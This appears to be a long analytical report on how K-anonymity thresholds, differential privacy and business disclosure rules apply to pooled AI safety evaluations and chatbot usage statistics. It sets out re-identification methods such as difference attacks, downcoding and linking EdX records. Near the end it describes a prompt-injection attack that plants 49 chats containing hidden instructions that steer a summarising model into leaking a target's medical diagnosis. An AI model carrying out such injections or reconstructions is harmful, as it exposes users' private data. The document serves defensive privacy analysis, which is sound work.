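Cormode also predicted people's occupations from counts protected by differential privacy, and at some settings did better than the attack on l-diverse groups. Both methods reveal how characteristics and occupations are related in the population, which is often what researchers want to know. This kind of inference is therefore a weak argument against K-anonymity in particular.

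### Subtracting one release from another

A difference attack compares two results whose underlying data differ by a single record. Suppose a developer publishes a table with 40 transcripts in the 60–100 band, then adds one transcript from a widely reported incident and publishes the table again. If the count rises to 41, anyone comparing the tables can tell that the new transcript is in that band, even though both counts are far above the threshold.

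Means are more revealing still. Becher and colleagues describe the mean, standard deviation and number of observations as "privacy-preserving summary statistics" . But if 40 transcripts have a mean severity of 12 and the mean is 14 after the update, the new transcript scored

41 × 14 − 40 × 12 = 94.

Rounding the means to one decimal place leaves an error of at most about 4 points here. If the developer had started with 1,500 transcripts, the error could be up to 150 points, which would hide the score completely. The claim is therefore much safer for large groups than for small ones.

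K-anonymity can fail even without an update. Suppose 39 of 40 transcripts score 0 and one scores 90. The mean is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 14.23. An analyst can work out from these figures that the scores add up to 90 and their squares to about 8,100, which is 90². If scores are never negative, the sum of the squares equals the square of the sum only when at most one score is above zero. The analyst can therefore conclude that one transcript scored 90 and the rest scored 0. Even if both figures were rounded to one decimal place, the analyst could still tell that at least one transcript scored 85 or more.

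Pass-or-fail tests have a simpler version of the problem. A failure rate of 0.18% in 5,000 runs means 9 failures. If the threshold rule prevents a developer from publishing that count, the developer shouldn't publish the rate either. An auditor who only looks for small whole numbers would miss the rate.

Two tables of the same data can also reveal a small group of records if their score bands have different boundaries. If one table shows 18 transcripts above 55 and another shows 12 above 61, then 6 lie in between. Developers can avoid this by using the same boundaries in every table. For updates, they can apply the threshold to the change in each count as well as to the count itself, holding back new transcripts until every cell that changes has gained at least 10. This would delay reports of rare failures, because their counts grow slowest.

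Systems that answer questions are harder to protect than published tables, because the attacker chooses what to compare. Cohen and Nissim (2020), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, point out that hiding small counts doesn't stop an attacker who mixes the target into a large group. Suppose an attacker knows that a dataset of 1,500 numbered transcripts contains exactly one in Welsh, and who wrote it. The attacker asks for three counts:

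| Question | Count |
|---|---|
| Transcripts with an even number | 750 |
| Transcripts with an even number, or in Welsh | 751 |
| Transcripts with an even number, or in Welsh with a score above 90 | 751 |

The second count shows that the Welsh transcript has an odd number, and the third shows that it scored above 90. A threshold of 500 would have allowed all three answers.

Cohen and Nissim proved a more general result, in which the attacker doesn't need to know anything about a person beforehand. Their basic theorem assumes that the records are independent strings of random bits, and that the system gives exact answers to a number of questions that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of records. The attacker can then describe one record so precisely that a chance match would be very unlikely. With about 40 questions, a random record has about a one in a trillion chance of fitting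 the description. They extend the result to less regular data, provided the records are varied enough and the questions are partly random.

DataSHIELD only partly prevents difference attacks. Avraam and colleagues list four modes. The default mode blocks functions that help with some other known attacks, but it allows the subset-selection functions that a difference attack uses. Researchers presumably need those functions for ordinary work, such as studying only patients over 60. A stricter mode blocks them. Avraam and colleagues also tell sites to load a fixed snapshot instead of live data, which stops an attacker from waiting for the next record to arrive. The algorithm by Becher and colleagues gives an attacker no chance to choose questions, because each site sends only one table.

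### Two releases about the same person

Hospitals in the same city may treat the same patients and publish their data without consulting each other. In the example by Ganta and colleagues, a second hospital publishes a table with K = 6. Alice is 28 and has been to both hospitals, and her employer knows this. Her age and postcode place her in one group in each table:

| Hospital | K | Conditions in Alice's group |
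|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2 patients) |
| Second | 6 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2 patients), cancer (2 patients) |

Only AIDS is in both lists, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis, although each table met its own standard.

Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two census datasets, of 30,162 and 70,187 people. From each they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately, treating occupation as the sensitive value. At K = 5, the attack revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first dataset and about 60% in the second. It narrowed the possibilities to four or fewer for more than 60% in the first and about 95% in the second. The first dataset had 14 possible occupations and the second had 247. In further tests, the attack removed more anonymity when the sensitive values were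 more varied, because two varied lists of values are less likely to overlap by chance.

The experiment assumed that the attacker could find each person's group. With one of the anonymisation methods, the attacker can't be certain of the group, but a simple rule identified it correctly about 70% of the time. Adding l-diversity or t-closeness reduced the damage but didn't prevent it, because two varied lists can still have only one value in common.

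People who use several chatbots are in the same position as Alice. Suppose two developers publish counts of users with flagged conversations, by country, age group and type of concern. For Icelanders under 30, one developer reports 14 users for self-harm and 11 for malware, while the other reports 12 for self-harm and 10 for extremism. Both report 0 for every other concern. Someone who knows that a young Icelander is in both tables can conclude that the concern was self-harm. This would be wrong if the person had talked to the two chatbots about different problems, but the conclusion could harm them either way.

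Ganta and colleagues did not regard their results as exposing a flaw in K-anonymity, because its designers never intended it for independent releases. They also found that a third or fourth release made the attack considerably stronger when K was small, but added little when K was large. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits the combined privacy loss from several releases. Developers in a pool could at least agree on which attributes to publish, though they couldn't tell how many users they shared without comparing user lists.

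### Undoing the merging

Anonymisation software is usually designed to preserve as much detail as possible. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that this can reveal hidden data. Suppose a release with K = 2 covers four people and records whether each is old and whether each is rich. It shows two young people who are not rich, and two old people whose wealth is hidden. If both old people had been rich, or neither had, their rows would already have matched and the software would not have needed to hide anything. A reader who knows that the software hides no more than necessary can therefore conclude that exactly one of them is rich.

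Cohen built this idea into an attack called downcoding, which replaces the broad categories in a release with narrower ones that are still correct. Two theorems show how far it can go, and both make the same assumptions about the anonymisation:

- It is minimal, so no value could be more specific without breaking K-anonymity.
- It uses a fixed hierarchy of categories, such as city, country and continent, chosen without looking at the data.

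Both theorems also assume that the records are independent draws from one distribution, that the attacker knows this distribution and the hierarchy, and that the number of attributes grows faster than the logarithm of the number of records. For any K of at least 2, there is a distribution and a hierarchy for which the attack works on every minimal method. In the first theorem, the attacker almost always narrows at least three eighths of the attributes for a fixed share of the records. In the second, the attacker narrows every attribute of every record with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but the data are more artificial.

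Defenders of K-anonymity can object that Cohen constructed the data to suit the attack. He replies that even a contrived example proves that the protection depends on an unstated assumption about the data. He also considers the data in the first theorem fairly natural, since they consist of clusters with some tightly packed records and some scattered ones. But the theorems don't show that a typical dataset is at risk. Cohen did not test the attack on the available anonymisation programs, and as far as he knew, none of the free ones guaranteed minimality.

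Nobody has established whether downcoding works on the tables that Becher and colleagues propose. Their score bands come from the data instead of a fixed hierarchy, and a table of severity scores has one attribute, not a growing number. The idea behind downcoding still applies in a small way, because the algorithm closes a band as soon as the counts allow. If a band at the first site contains 10 transcripts without the safeguard and 23 with it, the band must have closed when the group without the safeguard reached 10. Ignoring ties, the highest score in the band therefore belongs to a transcript without the safeguard. This fact about one transcript is harmless, and there is no known way to build it into a larger attack.

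Cohen attacked real data without using downcoding. Harvard and MIT had published records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, EdX, with K = 5. Experts in privacy and statistics oversaw the anonymisation, and the universities' lawyers guided it. The universities anonymised 17 sets of attributes separately. One set was the combination of courses a student had taken, and each of the others covered a single course, with the student's gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts. Nobody required the sets to be 5-anonymous together, and 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique when Cohen combined them. Even allowing for details that students had left blank, he could be sure that 9,125 were unique.

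He then paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools and searched for 135 of the students by the course certificates they had earned. He matched three of them to named profiles and estimated that the matches were 90 to 95% likely to be correct. The ethics board did not let him contact the students to check. All three had failed to complete at least one course, and their profiles did not mention this.

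Three out of 135 is a low success rate, but the attack took little skill. Developers would make the same mistake if they published separate tables of the same conversations by language, date and type of task, and readers could link the entries for each conversation. Each table could satisfy the threshold even if the linked entries identified one person. Applying the threshold to all the attributes together would prevent this, but it would spread the transcripts over many more cells, most of which the developers would have to merge.

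### Singling out one record

The EU's GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Recital 26, one of its explanatory notes, says that deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the "means reasonably likely to be used", such as singling out. The Article 29 Working Party, an official advisory body, concluded that K-anonymity removes the risk of singling out.

Cohen and Nissim disagree, and they offer a mathematical definition to settle the question. An attacker isolates a record by giving a description that fits exactly one record in the dataset. This can happen by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on March 15th" fits exactly one of them with probability

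365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%,

treating all birthdays as equally likely. An attacker who has seen no data at all can do this, so it isn't evidence of a leak. Cohen and Nissim therefore count an attack as singling out only if the description is so specific that it would almost never fit anyone by chance, and the release makes success much more likely.

One of their examples is a method that sorts the records, splits them into groups of K and publishes each group's lowest and highest values. If the values are precise enough to be unique, each published value singles out a record with certainty. Score bands would have the same problem if their boundaries were real scores. Becher and colleagues avoid it by placing each inner boundary at a random point between two scores.

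That protection depends on drawing the random point only once. If the scores on either side are 55 and 63 and a site reruns the program for every new study, the published boundaries will scatter between those two numbers. After 19 runs, the lowest and highest would on average span 90% of the gap, nearly revealing both scores. A site should save its first set of boundaries and reuse it.

The upper end of the table is weaker, because one of the options that Becher and colleagues offer for it isn't random. In the earlier example, a site added the average gap of 4 minutes to its longest run of 93 minutes and ended the band at 97. Suppose that band holds 18 runs and starts at a published boundary of 24 minutes. Eighteen runs have 17 gaps, so someone who knows the formula can work backwards:

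longest run = (17 × 97 + shortest run in the band) / 18.

The shortest run in the band isn't published, but it should be a little above 24. Using 24 gives 92.9 minutes, almost exactly the hidden value. Becher and colleagues don't discuss this calculation. A site can prevent it by leaving the band open or using a natural limit.

Cohen and Nissim also proved that K-anonymity allows singling out in general, not only when a method publishes real values. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

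- The records are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The release always includes at least one group no larger than some fixed size.
- The records are varied enough to be very hard to guess.

The attacker's chance of success is then about 37% times the probability that the published description of a group is very specific. The description narrows the search to a few records, and a lucky guess picks out one of them.

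A table with a single severity score is far from meeting the third condition. Cohen and Nissim measure variety by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most common value. If half of all transcripts score 0, the min-entropy is 1 bit. With 1,500 transcripts and groups of 10, the theorem needs more than 10 × log₂ 1,500, or about 106 bits. A score band is also too vague, because it fits a sizeable share of all transcripts. The theorem therefore doesn't show that such a table is unsafe, but a table outside the theorem can still be unsafe, as the example with the sorted ranges shows. A release that described each conversation by dozens of attributes could come much closer to meeting the condition.

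The definition has no official legal status. Cohen and Nissim present it as a minimum requirement for claiming that a method makes all personal data anonymous, and they accept that other readings of the law are possible. If regulators adopted their view, developers could no longer assume that a K-anonymous release of user data was exempt from the GDPR. This matters less for prompts that staff write for a test, which usually don't describe real people.

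### What a hidden count gives away

The threshold rule lets a site publish a 0, so hiding a count tells readers that it wasn't 0. Becher and colleagues include a worked example of their merging step with K = 10, in which the second site has too few control patients in the two lowest bands:

| Band | First site | Second site, true count | Second site, count in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 12 | 3 | 5.46 |
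| 2–4 | 10 | 7 | 4.54 |

As before, adding the second site's published counts gives the true total, here 10, and the fractions show that the algorithm has merged bands. The first site can also infer that neither band is empty at the second site, because if one were, the rule would have allowed counts of 0 and 10 without merging. Both true counts must therefore be between 1 and 9, though the first site can't tell that they are 3 and 7.

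This leak is usually minor for hospital patients, but with rare AI failures, the fact that one happened may be the most sensitive part. If four developers report 0 cases of a model helping with a biological weapon and the fifth merges that row with another, everyone who knows the rule will conclude that the fifth developer's model has done it at least once. If the other row is large, they will also conclude that it probably did so fewer than 10 times.

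Developers could close this gap by treating 0 like any other small count. A merged cell would then be consistent with no failures. But a developer whose model never failed could no longer say so, and sites would have to merge many more bands at the top of the scale, where most counts are 0. A compromise would be to decide which rows to merge before anyone sees the results, so that the choice of rows reveals nothing about them.

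### How likely the attacks are

Most attacks that expose a named person start from something the attacker already knows, such as Alice's age and postcode or a student's certificates. A table that contains only severity bands and whether a safeguard was present gives the attacker nothing comparable to look up, because few people know what score an automatic grader gave to someone's conversation. Defenders of K-anonymity have a strong case that this kind of table poses little risk to users.

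K-anonymity gives developers less protection. Competitors can subtract one table from another, draw inferences from merged rows and spot groups with identical results, all without personal details, and they have the motive and staff to try. K-anonymity was not designed to keep a company's failure rate secret, so developers that need this should rely on contracts or on a neutral organisation that publishes only combined results.

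Defenders can also point to the controls around a system such as DataSHIELD, which has authorised users, access agreements and a permanent log of every command. Svennblad and colleagues accept that a malicious analyst could in theory reconstruct some individual data, but the log makes the attack detectable. A published table has none of these controls, so anyone can download it and try to reconstruct individual data from it without being logged.

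Practitioners have dismissed earlier attacks by arguing that the data were badly anonymised or that only specialists could carry out the attacks. Cohen chose the EdX data partly to answer these objections, since experts had prepared the release to comply with American student privacy law and the attack needed only a LinkedIn subscription and some patience. His result answers the objections well for records with many attributes, but we can infer little from it about a table with one score.

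Recital 26 supports a practical approach, because not every conceivable means of identification is one that someone is "reasonably likely" to use. American student privacy law similarly protects only against identification by people without personal knowledge of the circumstances. Cormode argues that the right protection depends on who will receive the data, and that sharing with a colleague in another department calls for less than publishing on the web. By that standard, developers could reasonably send a table with a threshold of 10 to a standards body under contract, and still decide that the same table needs wider bands or added noise before they publish it.

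## What the threshold should count: transcripts, users, prompts or developers

A count of 10 in a hospital table usually means ten patients, so each patient is hidden among nine others. In an AI evaluation table, it means ten runs of a model, which might come from ten users or one, and from ten test prompts or one prompt repeated. The same K can therefore protect users well in one table and hardly at all in another. In most cases all ten runs belong to the same developer, so K does nothing to hide that developer's results from its competitors.

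The software that enforces a threshold doesn't distinguish between rows of data and the people they describe. Avraam and colleagues define the minimum in DataSHIELD as a number of observations, meaning rows. The Swiss stroke data had one row per admission, so a patient with two strokes could fill two rows. Repeated rows are a bigger problem with chatbot transcripts, because a user can easily have ten conversations in a day, while few patients have ten strokes.

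### Several transcripts from one user

Suppose a developer reports that 12 real conversations scored between 80 and 100 for severity, and 11 of them came from one person trying to jailbreak the model. The count meets a threshold of 10 conversations, but only two people produced them. If the first person can guess how the grader scored their 11 conversations, they also learn that exactly one other conversation scored in that range.

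The simplest solution is for the developer to keep one randomly chosen conversation per user before building the table. Every count is then a number of users. This also brings the conversations closer to the independence that the Mann-Whitney test requires. It changes the question slightly, though, because heavy users no longer have more influence than occasional ones. If the developer kept each user's worst conversation instead, the table would show how many users had ever seen a severe failure.

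Added noise has the same weakness. If a release protects each conversation with ε = 1, the guarantee for a user with ten conversations weakens to ε = 10. Including that user's conversations can then change the probability of a given released result by a factor of up to about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for a single conversation.

Whether a result meets the threshold can depend on the unit counted. If OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4 had one response per conversation, the published rate for supporting extremism would mean about 32 responses, well above a threshold of 10. But the rate alone doesn't show how many users were involved, and if there were only three, the result would fall below a threshold of 10 users.

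### The minimums developers already use

AI developers publish statistics on how people use their products, some with minimum group sizes. The best documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in *Clio*, one model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries into clusters and discards any with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then describes each remaining cluster, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

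A cluster has to meet both minimums, so one busy account can't create a cluster alone. Tamkin and colleagues don't give figures for the minimums when describing these safeguards. They say formal guarantees such as K-anonymity are difficult to apply to free text, so they rely on tests instead. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

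Anthropic turns off the minimums when it uses Clio to look for misuse and lets a small number of staff trace the results back to accounts. This makes sense for AI safety, since the rarest cases are often the most important. But outsiders see the version with minimums, which would miss a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio also supplies data for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than four million conversations. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) sets minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per region within a country. It lists these as minimum numbers of observations, without calling them a privacy rule. Because they count conversations instead of people, a small country could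 reach 200 with only a few dozen heavy users.

OpenAI counts users. In its 2025 study of ChatGPT use, it published only results that combined at least 100 users, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026).

| System or release | Minimum | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| DataSHIELD, default | 3 | Rows of data |
| Medical Informatics Platform | 10 | Patient records |
| Clio | Not given | Accounts and conversations |
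| Economic Index, January 2026 | 200 per country, 100 per region | Conversations |
| OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use | 100 | Users |

The developers' published minimums are far higher than the hospitals', but the developers have millions of conversations to work with. A minimum of 100 users removes little from a count of people who use a chatbot for homework, but it would hide nearly all the rare failures that a safety comparison needs. The minimums are also becoming harder to meet as releases become more detailed, because each extra breakdown makes the groups smaller. For the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) collected enough data to show usage by the hour.

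Even accounts may be the wrong unit to count if the secret belongs to an organisation. Fifty employees of one company could all ask a chatbot about the same unannounced product. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists this risk among possible harms. It also argues that no single group size is safe for every topic, since narrowing a cluster to twenty real people does less harm if the topic is swimming than if it is ending a relationship.

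### Filling a group with planted conversations

Requiring a minimum number of accounts assumes that the accounts belong to unconnected people. Annamalai and colleagues tested the case where an attacker controls nearly all of them. They ran a copy of Clio with a minimum cluster size of 50 on 1,000 real public chats, to which they added invented medical chats as targets. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease.

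The attacker writes a chat with the target's age, sex and symptom so that the system will cluster the two together. The attacker also hides instructions in the chat for the summarising model to include any medical history it finds, then submits 49 copies. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and the system publishes a description that may name the disease. Otherwise, the cluster is too small to be published. The 50-chat threshold is meant to hide the target, but it fails here because the attacker wrote the other 49 chats.

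With Claude models running the system, the attack named a disease for 17% of targets and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, it named one for 65% and was right 98% of the time. Clio's final privacy check, which the researchers tested separately, did not flag any of the 163 descriptions from which they had extracted a disease.

Larger datasets were safer. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the system used Claude models, the attack exposed 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. It announces the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The planted chats would also have to be picked in random sampling and pass human review.

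Sampling is probably the strongest of these defences. If a study used one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would need to plant about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations.

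Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data from its 2026 pilot, in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations. The specialists could not identify any user in two weeks, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially. The test is good evidence about attackers who only read the published data, but it did not cover attackers who plant conversations.

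AI developers that pool safety results may be more exposed to planting than this pilot was, because they would probably want to include every flagged conversation instead of a small sample. A table of counts has no summarising model to trick, but an attacker can still exploit the threshold. With K = 10, someone could plant 9 conversations in a cell that might otherwise be empty. If the developer then publishes a count for that cell, it must contain at least one conversation from someone else. Competitors could do this through ordinary accounts on each other's chatbots.

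Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the other records. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, a 2025 system that rebuilds Clio with added noise. With Claude models and ε = 25, the attacker was right 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. At ε = 50, the attacker was right 65% of the time. The improvement is encouraging because both settings give very weak formal guarantees. But Urania's descriptions are noticeably less useful than Clio's, and its guarantee covers one conversation, not everything a user has written.

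### Prompts that involve no user

When employees write the test prompts, there is no user to protect. The developer may still want to keep the prompts secret, but a threshold designed to protect patients' privacy is poorly suited to that purpose.

Suppose a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons has three prompts about one pathogen, and the developer runs each prompt five times. If the model helps in all 15 runs, the developer can publish the count under a threshold of 10 transcripts, and readers then know that all three prompts work. If the threshold were 10 distinct prompts, the developer would have to merge the three with others, and readers could no longer tell which had worked.

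Neither version protects the text of the prompts, because the table never contained it. Prompts leak in other ways, for example when a tester sends them to another company's model. Secure enclaves can protect against this. Beers and Toner note that better protection for prompts would also help private auditors, who could build a business on test sets that the companies they audit never see.

A threshold may not prevent the release of dangerous information either. In the 2026 pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company shared most of the clusters about misuse but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, even though those clusters had already met the minimum size. Wide use doesn't make a jailbreak safer to publish, and a widely used one is probably more reliable.

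Synthetic prompts involve no users, so a developer whose model failed 9 times in 5,000 runs could publish that count without exposing anybody. The same is true of a single failure. Developers that apply a hospital threshold to such tests lose their most important results and gain no privacy. They might still withhold a small count for commercial reasons, but they should then choose a rule that protects companies. Prompts adapted from real conversations are an exception, since they can contain details about the people who wrote them.

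### Subtracting your own results

Suppose two developers each run 1,000 tests and agree to publish only their combined number of failures, which is 60. The developer with 18 failures can subtract them from the total and learn that its competitor had 42. Thresholds of 10 and 50 would both allow the total to be published. Any K that allows the total also allows this subtraction, because K sets a minimum number of records, not developers.

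In a pool of three or more developers, each can subtract its own figures from the total to find only the combined total for the others, but developers that share their figures with each other can find the total for everyone outside their group. This doesn't require a secret agreement, because developers often publish safety results when they release a model. If one member of a three-developer pool publishes the figures it contributed, each of the other two can calculate the other's.

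Changes in membership can expose a whole company's results to a difference attack. If a pool publishes a table for five developers and then reissues it with a sixth developer's results added, even outsiders can subtract one table from the other to get the sixth developer's counts. The pool should therefore wait until several new members have joined before it reissues the table.

The band-selection method by Becher and colleagues reveals even more, because the second developer receives the first one's counts directly, without having to subtract. Competing developers would probably mind this, though hospitals may not. Developers could instead fix the bands in advance and add up their counts using secure multi-party computation, so that each sees only the total.

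Noise can't realistically hide a whole developer in a small pool. If the largest of the three developers in the running example could have up to 698 severe transcripts, hiding its contribution to a count at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 990. The three developers have only 1,500 transcripts in each group.

### Rules for business data

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they publish totals from company surveys. If a region has two cement makers, each can subtract its own sales from the regional total to find the other's. Agencies commonly use three kinds of rule to decide whether a total is safe to publish.

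A minimum-frequency rule requires a certain number of companies, often three. A dominance rule withholds the total if the largest few companies make up more than a set share of it, such as 75% for the largest one. The p-percent rule asks how closely one company could estimate another's figure. If the contributions are x₁, x₂ and so on, from largest to smallest, and T is their total, the agency withholds the total when

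T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁.

The formula describes how the second-largest company could estimate the largest company's figure, x₁. The second-largest company subtracts its own figure from the total to get T − x₂, the highest that x₁ could be. This estimate is too high by T − x₁ − x₂, the amount the remaining companies contributed. If that amount is less than p% of x₁, the estimate is too accurate.

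Suppose three AI developers have 90, 8 and 2 severe failures, for a total of 100. The developer with 8 subtracts its own count from the total and learns that the largest count is at most 92, which is only about 2% above the true count. The next table applies the rules to this total and to the 7, 5 and 3 transcripts above 90 in the running example.

| Rule | 90, 8 and 2 | 7, 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
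| Threshold, K = 10 | Publish (total 100) | Publish (total 15) |
| At least three developers | Publish | Publish |
| Largest share at most 75% | Withhold (90%) | Publish (47%) |
| p-percent rule, p = 10 | Withhold (2 is less than 9) | Publish (3 is more than 0.7) |

The larger total is less safe. In the second case, the developer whose count is 5 can only work out that the largest count is at most 10, which is 43% above the true value.

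The p-percent rule always rejects a total from two developers, because nothing remains after subtracting both developers' counts. The usual version assumes that developers don't work together to estimate another developer's count. To protect the largest developer from any two others working together, a pool can also subtract the third-largest count, x₃, before comparing the remainder with p% of x₁. A total can then pass only if at least four developers had failures.

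These rules are not a perfect fit for safety data, because they limit how precisely a competitor can estimate a number, and even a rough estimate of the worst failures may be damaging. The developer with 90 failures learns that the other two have 10 between them, so it knows that at least one of them has had a severe failure.

Agencies also check that readers can't work out a withheld number from the totals around it, so if they withhold one cell in a row, they usually withhold a second. Anthropic gives an example from its own releases. If a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. That is reasonable for frustrated users, but a developer would object if the withheld number were its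 count of successful weapons requests.

### Named comparisons and pooled estimates

No disclosure rule can hide a developer's result in a comparison that names the developer. A table that lists a 2% failure rate for one named developer's model and 5% for another's is meant to reveal those rates. Replacing the names with letters helps little in a small industry, because anyone who knows how many tests each company ran could match the counts of 698, 476 and 326 transcripts to the three developers.

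To control who sees the comparison, developers could have a neutral organisation collect the results and send each developer only its own failure rate and the pool's average. In a pool of three, the organisation should avoid sending the median, because that is the middle developer's exact rate.

Developers can answer some questions with a pooled estimate that names no one. For example, they can find out whether a safeguard works from its average effect, without ranking developers. Suppose the safeguard reduces the failure rate by 9, 6 and 3 percentage points at three developers, and they publish only the average of 6. The first developer can work out that the other two averaged 4.5, but not either one's result.

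A careful analysis should also report how much the effect varies between developers, but this can reveal individual results. The standard deviation here is 3 points. Together with the average, it gives the first developer two equations for the two unknown effects, which it can solve to get 6 and 3. It doesn't learn which developer had which effect, but with only two candidates it could probably guess. The pool could publish a rounded range instead, or wait until it has more members.

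Developers need to decide which secret they are protecting before they choose a rule:

| Asset | Who might learn it | Does the threshold rule protect it? | What would protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's conversation | Someone who knows the user, or an attacker who plants conversations | Partly, if it counts users | One conversation per user, few attributes, noise that covers each user's whole history |
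| A business customer's plans | The customer's competitors | Only if it counts organisations | Leaving out business accounts |
| The text of a test prompt | Other developers, and through them future models | No | Private test sets, enclaves, retiring prompts after use |
| Which prompts succeed | People looking for a working attack | Yes, if it counts distinct prompts and mixes successes with failures | Withholding item-level scores |
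| A way around a safeguard | People who want to misuse the model | No | Human review before release |
| One developer's results within a pooled total | Other members of the pool | No | At least four contributors, a p-percent rule, secure addition |
| A named developer's results | Everyone who sees the comparison | No | A contract that limits who sees it, or a pooled estimate instead |
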